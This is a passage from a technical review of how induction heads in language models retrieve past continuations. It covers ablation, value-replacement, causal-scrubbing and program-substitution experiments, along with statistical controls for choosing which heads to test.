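Saanum, Demircan and colleagues extended this in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. They drew eight tokens at random, arranged them in four different orders, called chunks, and repeated each chunk eight times, shuffling the order of the chunks. With three tokens, for example, "c" is followed by "a" in the chunk b c a but by "b" in the chunk c b a. A model therefore has to identify the current chunk to predict the next token.

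All the chunks are equally common, so frequency gives no help. By the end of a sequence, about a quarter of a token's earlier occurrences come from the right chunk. If a head multiplies the weight of each of these by $w$, the share of its attention on the right chunk is

$$\frac{w}{w+3}$$

An even split ($w = 1$) gives 25%. Reaching one half takes a $w$ of 3, and 90% takes a $w$ of 27.

Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict the sequences. The adaptive induction heads, in later layers, became selective as the sequence went on, while the static ones, in earlier layers, kept attending to continuations from any chunk. The main results also held in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B.

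Match length can explain much of this too. In a random order of eight tokens, a given token directly follows another given token only one time in eight, so the current token and the one before it usually identify the chunk. The exception is the first token of each chunk, which follows a token from a different chunk. A harder version of the task, in which the chunks form larger repeating patterns, requires information from further back, and some heads became selective on that version too.

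To test whether the predictions depended on these heads, the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero. The two smaller models fell to chance accuracy, and the largest stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of random non-induction heads had little or no effect. This is strong evidence that the models need their induction heads for the task. The ablation removed static heads as well as adaptive ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive heads.

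### Where the context comes from

An induction head can distinguish chunks only if something has already marked each position with its context. Saanum and colleagues looked for that information by training probes on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. The probes were more than 90% accurate for several heads, which the researchers call context-matching heads.

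One of these, head 4 in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends to the previous token. In the minimal induction circuit, such a head would only pass on that token's identity. When the researchers removed head 4, head 3 in layer 14 continued to attend to past continuations but almost completely lost its preference for those from the right chunk. This makes sense because by layer 13, the vector at the previous position also contains information about earlier tokens. A chain of heads that each attend one token back can therefore carry context over a longer distance. Other heads must still have supplied the previous token's identity, because head 3 still found continuations.

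Removing all context-matching heads sharply reduced the model's accuracy and the induction heads' selectivity, while removing the same number of random other heads did much less damage. However, the researchers chose the random heads only from those whose outputs contained little information about the chunks, and did not match them to the context-matching heads by layer or attention pattern. Some of the difference could therefore arise because the context-matching heads matter for other reasons. The result for the single pair of heads is more informative, because the induction head lost its selectivity but could still find continuations.

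One test prompt, written in natural sentences, mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge. It then returns to the Alamo and ends with "how much I liked San". Head 3 in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while head 3 in layer 2 attended about equally to both.

But the Alamo appears in the prompt only *after* "San Antonio", so the vector at "Antonio" contains no mention of it for the head to match. The model may have learned in training that the Alamo is in San Antonio. Or earlier layers may have linked the two at the first "Alamo" and carried that link forward to the final "San". Either way, the final position may already contain information about Antonio before the head runs.

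*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes such a route, which it calls reflexive. An earlier mechanism retrieves a pointer to the answer, and a later one uses the pointer to find the answer in the text. The paper distinguishes this from finding an item by its position among groups of related items, or through another word in the same group. If head 3 in layer 19 works reflexively, other components choose the occurrence, and the head's attention shows which one they chose.

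The model can't answer every prompt from what it learned in training. In one, the invented planet Fulty has less sunlight than Julty, and the question is which planet someone who likes the sun would visit. But the model could use what it already knows for many of the others, such as one about Stephen King and Stephen Hawking.

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) also found selective attention in Llama-2-7B, where the main induction heads attended to a repeated country more or less strongly depending on the context. These heads were most sensitive to the order of the countries when the wording of the second pair matched across sentences.

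### Primacy and recency

A head may also favour an occurrence simply because of its position. In *Beyond Semantics*, a two-token match identified one of five episodes, but Bajaj and colleagues found that recall also depended on the episode's position. Llama, Mistral and Qwen generally gave the correct token a higher probability when its episode was near the end of the prompt. The paper's abstract describes recall as weakest in the middle of the prompt, which fits less well with the steady advantage for later episodes in its results.

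Removing heads with high induction scores often spread the probability over the last tokens of several episodes. These heads therefore seem to help the model tell the episodes apart as well as copy, although removing 50 or 100 random heads sometimes disturbed recall of the episodes too. In the paper's simpler experiment, with one recurring token and no episodes, removing induction heads reduced the average probability of the continuations more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved removing ten heads or fewer. The differences in probability were tiny, with a median of 0.000035.

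The evidence is mixed on whether models generally favor recent occurrences. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, also by Bajaj and colleagues, found slightly higher probabilities for the last words of a 500-word list in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. That result and Farrell's small model might suggest that they do, but results from prompts that repeatedly update a value suggest otherwise. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a series of values for the same key and asked for the last one. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of that key. With few updates they came from just before the final value, and with more updates from much further back.

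*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared this kind of error with its opposite, in which later values interfere with recalling earlier ones. Earlier values interfered more in all 39 models tested. A model whose heads always read the latest occurrence would handle these updates correctly. If attention were split evenly over the updates, the last of 50 values would get 2% of it. With the discount of 0.88 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's coin-flip predictions, the latest value would get about 12%, however many came before. Both calculations fit the pattern of interference better than a strict latest-occurrence rule does, but neither study of updates examined attention heads.

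### Counting, selection and a division of labour

In nearly all the controlled experiments on heads described here, the competing continuations occur equally often. "Antonio" and "Francisco" each follow "San" once, each of the five episodes appears once, and each chunk appears eight times. These designs can reveal a head that chooses by recency, match length or content, but a head that follows frequency would show no preference. The novels contain unequal counts, but the baseline used there already accounts for frequency.

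Some heads do not seem to favor any one occurrence, including head 4 in layer 15 and the static heads in earlier layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They are the best candidates for heads that retrieve frequent continuations, but this still needs testing with continuations that appear different numbers of times.

The evidence that heads select among occurrences is stronger, at least for heads in the middle and later layers. Most of the strong retrieving heads in Mistral-7B attend more to longer matches, and removing a single context-matching head in Qwen stopped an induction head from selecting the right chunk. The evidence that heads choose by content, beyond what match length explains, is weaker and comes mainly from Oskin's comparison with text-only rules and from 32 short test cases.

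These results could fit together if some heads count and others select. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy one token at a time from heads that carry the meaning of a whole word. It finds the whole-word heads by transferring a head's output into another prompt and checking whether later parts of a multi-token word become more likely. Oskin suggests that the token route amounts to a count of what followed the current token, and that the reader heads add a choice that a count can't make. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) similarly distinguishes repeating the most recent pronoun from retrieving the pronoun that belongs to a particular person. Its ablations support a separate route for retrieving a person's pronoun, but the token route there follows recency rather than frequency, so copying a token literally is not the same as counting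 its occurrences.

The division may also be less clear-cut. Head 4 splits its attention evenly over intact repetitions and puts little on a scrambled one, so a single head can do some of both, as the soft context-matching estimator does.

A group of heads can even appear to count occurrences when most of them don't. Suppose one head reads the first occurrence, one reads the latest and one splits its attention evenly across all of them, like heads 6, 1 and 4 respectively. Suppose also that each head adds $g$ to a token's logit per unit of attention on it, and that B has followed the current token three times and C twice. Averaged over all ten possible orders, each head favours B by $0.2g$, so the group favours B by $0.6g$, the same as if all three heads split their attention evenly. But in the order C B B B C, the heads that read the first and latest occurrences both add to C's logit, and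 the group favours C by $1.8g$. In the order B C B C B, the group favours B by $2.2g$.

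## Testing whether predictions depend on the retrieval

Even if a group of heads reads the three Reeds and writes towards Reed, the prediction may not depend on them. An experimenter can test this by changing something inside the model as it runs and measuring the change in $D$, the logit of B minus that of C. Removing a head shows whether the prediction depends on anything the head does. Cutting the head's attention to chosen occurrences shows whether the prediction depends on what it reads there. Replacing the value it reads at one occurrence shows whether the output changes with the token at that position, which comes closest to testing retrieval.

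### Removing a head

An ablation can replace a head's output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its output on one other input (resampling), and the result depends on which one is used. Suppose a head slightly favours B, so it always adds 0.30 to $D$, and that it also adds 0.44 when B is the frequent continuation and subtracts 0.44 when C is. The table shows the effect of ablating this head in a history where B is frequent, counting only the head's direct contribution to the logits.

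| Replacement | Contribution before | Contribution after | Drop in $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Average over histories, half with B frequent and half with C | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Average over histories with B frequent | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Output on one random history of either kind | 0.74 | 0.74 or −0.14 | 0 or 0.88 |

The balanced average isolates the 0.44 that comes from frequency. Zero ablation removes both this effect and the fixed preference for B. It can also disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to retrieval, because those layers were trained with the head's usual output. Using an average over histories that all favour B hides the frequency effect completely. Resampling gives the right answer on average but takes many draws.

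The 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues covered 34 models and included more than 50,000 head ablations, all in the smaller ones. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small attention-only models, nearly all of this improvement came from the induction heads. They graded their evidence themselves:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
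|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some of the improvement | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim about most of the improvement gets a lower grade in small models with MLPs because attention and MLP layers can produce the improvement together, so ablating a head no longer measures its own share. These grades describe the evidence in 2022, and researchers have since ablated heads in much larger models. The measure also can't show which continuation a head retrieves, because a head that always copied the latest one would make later tokens easier to predict too.

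In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues ablated heads in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used their free-recall test, in which one word from a 500-word list appears again at the end. They zeroed the attention of the heads with the highest induction scores, or of random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the average probability of the word that had followed the repeated one, for the base models:

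| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0038 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0017 | 0.0001 | 0.0041 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0713 | 0.0028 | 0.0368 |

Removing induction heads nearly eliminated the effect in Qwen and Gemma. In Llama, the probability was four times higher with random heads removed than with induction heads removed, but removing induction heads hardly changed it from the intact model, while removing random heads raised it. The comparison therefore needs to include the intact model to show which removal caused the difference. The researchers suggest that some of the random heads normally work against this kind of copying.

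Their ranking of heads may also be imprecise. Llama's induction scores averaged above 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the scores differ little between heads. On a similar test, Ma and colleagues found an average of only 0.023 for Llama heads outside the group they selected.

Bajaj and colleagues also tried a milder ablation that makes a head attend evenly to all positions, which lowered the probability less. This ablation is flawed as a test of frequency because a copying head that attends evenly to the whole history still boosts each token in proportion to its total count, which is one of the rival explanations.

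Their second task is closer to the problem of competing continuations. The prompt showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the tenth list. By then, a given letter had appeared about ten times in the earlier lists and copies, usually with a different letter after it. A head that weighted all occurrences equally would give the correct continuation only about 9% of its attention. But intact Llama and Qwen models followed a letter with the correct next one at least 97% of the time, so something in them selects by recency, match length or the structure of the lists.

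This selection seems to depend on the heads with high induction scores. Removing 50 of them lowered the figure to 28% in the instruction-tuned Llama and 0% in the instruction-tuned Qwen, whereas removing 50 random heads left it at 90% and 100%. The difference disappeared with 100 heads removed, because removing 100 random heads also lowered the figure to 21% in Llama and 0% in Qwen.

The abilities a model keeps after an ablation can be as informative as those it loses. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* ablated token-copying heads by replacing their outputs with their averages over 1,024 random documents. Llama-2-7B then failed to copy lists of nonsense tokens but could still translate words and give synonyms. With 32 of these heads ablated, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat word for word, for example changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python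 loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Ablating the heads that carry whole-word meanings instead damaged translation and left exact copying intact. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

Removing each set of heads damaged different tasks, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the damage. The model might still prefer Reed without any token-copying heads, because the whole-word heads can retrieve the name. Testing with nonsense tokens rules out retrieval by the whole-word heads.

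### Cutting attention to chosen occurrences

An experimenter can block a head's attention to particular occurrences instead of removing the head. There are two ways to do this, and they differ in what happens to the attention that the blocked positions would have received. For example, a head with a gain of 2.2 that splits its attention evenly over three B's and two C's has a $D$ of 0.44. Deleting the weights on the C's after the softmax leaves the B's with their total weight of 0.60 and raises $D$ to 1.32. Setting the scores of the C's to minus infinity before the softmax gives the B's all the attention and raises $D$ to 2.2. The two methods nearly agree when most of the attention is on a sink, because the sink receives most of the freed weight.

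Blocking a head's attention to any part of the input may do some general damage, so the effect should be compared with that of blocking an equally large part elsewhere. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, made this comparison in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. Each question concerned one of four pictures in a grid. They blocked attention from a set of 100 heads to either the relevant picture or another one, and compared the probability of the correct answer. For heads selected by their attention from the words of the question, blocking the relevant picture lowered the probability by 0.19 to 0.38 more than blocking another picture did. For heads selected by their attention from the last token of the prompt, the difference was at most 0.007.

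In a related test on the first kind of head, blocking the heads' attention from the question and answer options to the image had the full effect, while blocking it only from the last token had none. The same could happen with past continuations. If tokens between the last "Mr Reed" and the final "Mr" already contain information about the earlier names, blocking attention only from the final "Mr" would leave that information available.

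### Replacing the value at a source position

A cut shows that an occurrence matters but not that the head copies the token there. To test for copying, the experimenter keeps the head's attention fixed and replaces the value vector at one position with the one from another prompt that has a different token there. If the head copies, the output should shift toward the substituted token.

*Copying Before Suppression* does this with unfinished sentences about two people. In one of them, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. The researchers identified heads that contribute to this error and replaced only the values those heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The output followed the substitution in all three model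 sizes:

| Model | Heads changed | Logit of the original name | Logit of the substituted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

A head that boosted the repeated name for some other reason, such as detecting the repetition, would not produce this pattern. Another experiment in *Copying Before Suppression* shows why the direction of the change matters. Replacing the entire residual stream at the second mention with a vector from a matched prompt shifted the 160M model's preference by 0.95, and a random vector of the same length shifted it almost as much, by 0.92. Information at that position matters, but the experiment can't show that the model copies a name from it.

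The value replacement shows that the heads copy, but not that they retrieve a past continuation. In the example, the last token is "to", which was followed by "the" earlier in the sentence, but the heads copy a name from elsewhere in the sentence.

Kim tested the link between a token and its continuation more directly. The inputs were 256-token segments that appeared twice. In the first copy, Kim swapped two tokens that had different continuations, so that the current token now preceded a distractor instead of the right answer. The tokens in the input stayed the same overall. Kim then restored the output of a single previous-token head at the position of the answer, and measured

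$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{swapped}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{swapped}}}$$

where $D$ compares the answer with the distractor. In two training runs of an ordinary 12-layer transformer, this recovered 0.50 and 0.26 of the difference. Restoring the head's output from an unrelated example recovered nothing. The mark left by that one head, which records the preceding token, therefore carries a good part of the information that the model uses to find the continuation.

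### A dose-response test for frequency

Kim's swap changes the only continuation present. To test frequency, the experimenter needs several continuations and must change them from B to C one at a time. None of the experiments on heads described here does this, but this test would distinguish the rival rules more clearly than any ablation.

Start with five occurrences of A, all followed by B, and change the continuations to C from the oldest to the newest. To keep the total counts constant, each change can exchange a B for a spare C elsewhere in the text. For a head with a gain of 2.2, the rules predict these values of $D$:

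| Continuations changed to C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Fading by half | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| Most frequent only | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Most recent only | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| First only | 2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

Changing the occurrences from newest to oldest instead would alter every row except those for an even split and the most frequent continuation. Changing each occurrence separately is also useful. If the head's contributions are additive, changing occurrence $j$ lowers $D$ by $2gA_{ij}$, so the experimenter can use the five shifts to infer each occurrence's weight from the output alone, then compare those weights with the head's measured attention.

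The prediction can also come from an individual head's measured writes. In the earlier direct attribution example, a head put 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 of its attention on three B's, and each unit of attention on B added 7 to $D$. Each unit of attention on C subtracts 7, so changing a B to a C should lower the head's contribution by 14 times the attention on that token. Changing the three B's one at a time should therefore lower it by 2.8, 2.1 and 1.4.

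Changing the input affects every route through the model, so the test needs a second version that changes only the values the chosen heads read. Suppose each change to the input lowers $D$ by 0.88, and replacing only the corresponding value in the chosen heads lowers it by 0.60. Then about two thirds of the effect passes through what those heads copy from the occurrences. The rest may come from other heads, or from changes in where the chosen heads attend. In small models the attention should hardly change, since Olsson and colleagues note that the attended token itself hardly affects an induction head's attention score.

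The steps can be unequal even if the model counts occurrences. For example, a model that adds one to the count of each of the two continuations and predicts the resulting odds exactly would produce log-odds steps of 0.88, 0.63, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.88. Distinguishing this curve from a straight line requires precise measurements, but both are easy to distinguish from a rule that follows one occurrence.

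### Scrubbing an account of the circuit

Causal scrubbing extends resampled ablation from single heads to a whole explanation of how a circuit works. The explanation specifies which information each part of the circuit uses. The experimenter replaces all other information with information from another, randomly chosen text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before.

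Researchers applied the method to the two induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model, at tokens where induction tends to help. The intact model's loss was 0.160. Replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts raised it to 0.213. The score for an explanation is the share of this increase that it avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

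They began with the textbook account, in which the induction head's queries and values come from the tokens alone and its keys come only from the previous-token head. They then allowed the circuit more information in stages:

| What the account allows | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
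| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The textbook account describes what the heads copy much better than what determines where they attend. Allowing matches on the last three tokens helped considerably, which suggests that even these small heads match on more than one token. The last version recovers the most but is the least specific, because it leaves several first-layer heads unexplained.

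The same approach could test whether only the counts matter, by replacing a head's output with its output on another history that has the same number of B's and C's after A, but in a different order and with different filler. If the head follows frequency, $D$ shouldn't change. If it uses the latest occurrence of A, $D$ would change whenever the token after the last A differs between the two histories.

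### Choosing heads and controls

Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads. Even if none of them had any effect, a test at the 5% level would pick out about 51. Measuring the selected heads on the same inputs will give an effect that is partly noise, so the selection and the final test need separate data.

*Copying Before Suppression* is unusually careful to use separate prompts for choosing heads and for measuring the effect of ablating them. The researchers screened every head on one set of prompts, ranked those that passed on another, and then fixed the list. They divided the remaining names and sentence templates into two non-overlapping groups. They used one group to compute the average outputs for the ablation, from prompts with no repeated name, and the other to measure the ablation's effect. The ablation shifted the logit difference towards the correct name by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models.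 A test of frequency could divide token pairs in the same way.

Even with separate data, a drop in performance may only show that removing heads does damage. Control heads provide the comparison, and Kim's study shows how much depends on choosing them well. Kim ablated the three heads that attend most to the previous token, and measured accuracy on tokens that complete a pair first seen more than 64 positions earlier. One pool of controls consisted of 100 random sets of three heads. Another consisted of 100 sets matched to the targets on attention pattern and output size. If $b$ of the $R$ control sets do at least as much damage as the target heads, then

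$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

Kim ran four tests per model and training run, comparing the target heads with each pool both with and without first-layer controls. In one run of the ordinary transformer, the $p$-values were 0.010, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.030. All four are below 0.05, but running four tests raises the chance of a false positive. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The two values of 0.010 pass, but the two of 0.030, both from comparisons with random heads, fail because the next limit is 0.025. In the other run, all four tests passed.

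First-layer heads were the biggest problem for the comparison with control heads. In one model with separate weights for context and prediction, removing the control heads did at least as much damage as removing the target heads in 65 of the 100 matched control sets. None did once Kim excluded the first layer. Excluding those heads makes sense because removing one can harm everything that builds on its output. But Kim added this step after seeing the data, so the result is weaker than one from a test planned in advance. The matching also didn't equalise how much removing target and control heads harms predictions in general.

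Control heads can be matched too closely to the heads being tested. *Copying Before Suppression* describes controls matched on six measures, including how strongly a head's values reflect the name it reads. Heads that match a copying head on all six may well copy too. If removing them harms predictions as much as removing the selected heads, the selected heads aren't unique, but predictions may still depend on retrieval.

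Comparing selected heads with only one random set can make the same heads look far better or far worse than chance, depending on which set is drawn. Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to attend to one picture and measured how much this moved the model's answer towards that picture. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and +0.17, while random sets drawn from the same layers scored between −0.34 and +0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used a single random set.

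In the necessity test, which blocks the heads' attention to the image, random sets of heads scored close to zero. Two of the twelve selected sets scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. Random heads can still change an answer when an experimenter forces their attention, even if the model doesn't normally depend on them. Experiments that multiply a head's attention to a past continuation therefore risk making a head look important when the model doesn't normally use it.

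The number of control draws also limits how small a $p$-value can be. With 20 control sets, the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to be significant after correcting for twelve tests. Reaching significance after that correction takes at least 239 sets. Testing all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B separately would take more than 20,000 draws per head, which is another reason to narrow down the candidates first on separate data.

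### When other heads compensate

An ablation measures how the rest of the model behaves without a head, which isn't the same as what the head contributed. McDougall and colleagues found that suppressing heads suppressed a name less once the heads that copied it were ablated. Olsson and colleagues point out that the final normalisation can also hide a head's importance when another head does something similar, because it rescales whatever remains.

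*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that Llama-2-7B could still copy lists of English words after researchers ablated either the token-copying heads or the whole-word heads. From either ablation alone, one might conclude that the ablated heads play no part in copying English.

Removing two sets of heads separately and then together reveals this kind of overlap. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the drops in $D$ from removing each set and $\Delta_{12}$ is the drop from removing both, the overlap is

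$$\Delta_{12} - (\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

A positive value means that each set partly compensates for the loss of the other. Saanum and colleagues ablated all induction heads at once, which avoids this problem but doesn't show what each head does. Bajaj and colleagues found that removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number throughout the model, which suggests that their function is spread over many layers.

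The experimenter can measure compensation directly by ablating a head twice, first with the outputs of all later components held at their original values, then with those outputs allowed to change. If $D$ falls by 0.44 in the first run and by 0.15 in the second, later components made up for 0.29.

Accuracy can understate a head's role even when no other component compensates for its removal. In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, ablating the main suppressing head lowered the logit difference by 1.59, but the model still gave the correct name the higher logit 99% of the time. In the 160-million-parameter model, the logit difference fell by 2.66 and accuracy was still 78%.

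### Replacing heads with programs

The interventions so far mostly test whether a model needs what a head does. Researchers can also test whether a proposed rule is sufficient, by putting the rule in the head's place. Adam Scherlis did this by hand when he substituted idealised attention scores in a small model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automated the approach. They showed a language model examples of a head's attention, had it write a Python program that predicts the attention from the text alone, and scored the program by the overlap between real attention $A$ and predicted attention $\hat A$:

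$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

They then ran the model with the program's attention in place of the head's own, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. This changes only where the head reads, because its original weights still determine what it writes.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16%. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, replacing heads raised perplexity less than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads they replaced are mostly attention sinks that contribute little to the model's predictions. The small rise in perplexity from replacing those heads is therefore weak evidence that the programs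 capture anything important. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads, far more than zeroing did, presumably because a head with the wrong attention still passes on information, but from the wrong positions.

The overlap score has a similar weakness when used to study retrieval. If a head's attention halves from each of five past continuations to the next, and a program splits its attention evenly over them, their overlap is 0.46. If both instead put 90% of their attention on a sink and divide the rest as before, the overlap rises to 0.93, although the program is just as wrong about how the head divides its attention among the continuations.

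Programs could still test frequency well if the experimenter wrote one for each rival rule. One would split attention evenly over the past continuations, another would attend only to the latest, and a third would give more weight to longer matches. All would leave the head's sink attention and output weights unchanged. The experimenter would run each program in the same heads on histories where the rules differ, and compare the resulting $D$ with that of the intact model on every history. If only the even split reproduced $D$ across all the counts and orders, equal weighting would be enough to explain what those heads contribute on these inputs. A tie between programs would be harder to interpret, because the rest of the model might compensate for a wrong rule as it does for a missing head.
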